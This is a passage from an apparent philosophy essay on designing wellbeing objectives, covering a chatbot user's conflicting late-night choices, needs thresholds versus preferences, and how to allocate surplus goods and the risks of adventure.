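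Tom's choices can also conflict. On Sunday he asks the chatbot to stop talking to him at midnight, so that he will get up in time for lunch with other people. At one in the morning on Tuesday he tells it to carry on. A list of needs that includes autonomy doesn't determine which choice to respect. Kirk and colleagues suggest that systems could include deliberate friction to stop people losing abilities they no longer use. For example, Tom could remove the midnight limit whenever he liked, but the change would take effect the next day. This favours the choices Tom makes when planning over those he makes when tired, and someone for whom the late conversation is the best part of the week could reasonably object.

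### What needs leave unranked

In a city where everybody had enough food, warmth, safety and company, people would still want other things. *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that accomplishing something, knowing certain basic metaphysical and moral truths, and having deep personal relations might all enhance a life. People can go on gaining from art and knowledge long after they have enough to avoid serious harm. But once everyone's needs are met, a needs-based objective gives a city the same score whether or not it has a concert hall or an observatory.

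Fardell compares such goods to silos that a person can fill to different levels. A good life may require some minimum in each silo, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in another. Above the minimum, people may be able to trade one good for another, but the concept of need doesn't fix the rate. No single rate would suit everyone. Griffin thought that accomplishment is valuable for anybody, but that someone especially prone to anxiety might be better off without the struggle for it.

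Preferences are a better guide above the need thresholds than below them, because people who have enough are less likely to have adapted to deprivation and their mistakes usually do them less harm. A designer could therefore use needs up to the thresholds and people's own choices above them, perhaps by giving everyone an equal share of the surplus in money. People could spend their shares on paints or guitar lessons, but few could buy a concert hall, so the residents would have to decide together whether to build one.

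Adventure is harder to fit into this scheme, because it often puts basic needs at risk. A mountaineer may risk her life to reach a summit, although safety is near the bottom of Maslow's hierarchy and the need she hopes to meet by climbing is probably near the top. An allocator that gave her safety strict priority would close the mountain to climbers. If it treated safety as something it owed her but she could decline, it would let her climb and would fund a rescue service. It would then have to decide how much danger rescuers should face in a storm to save someone who had chosen to climb.
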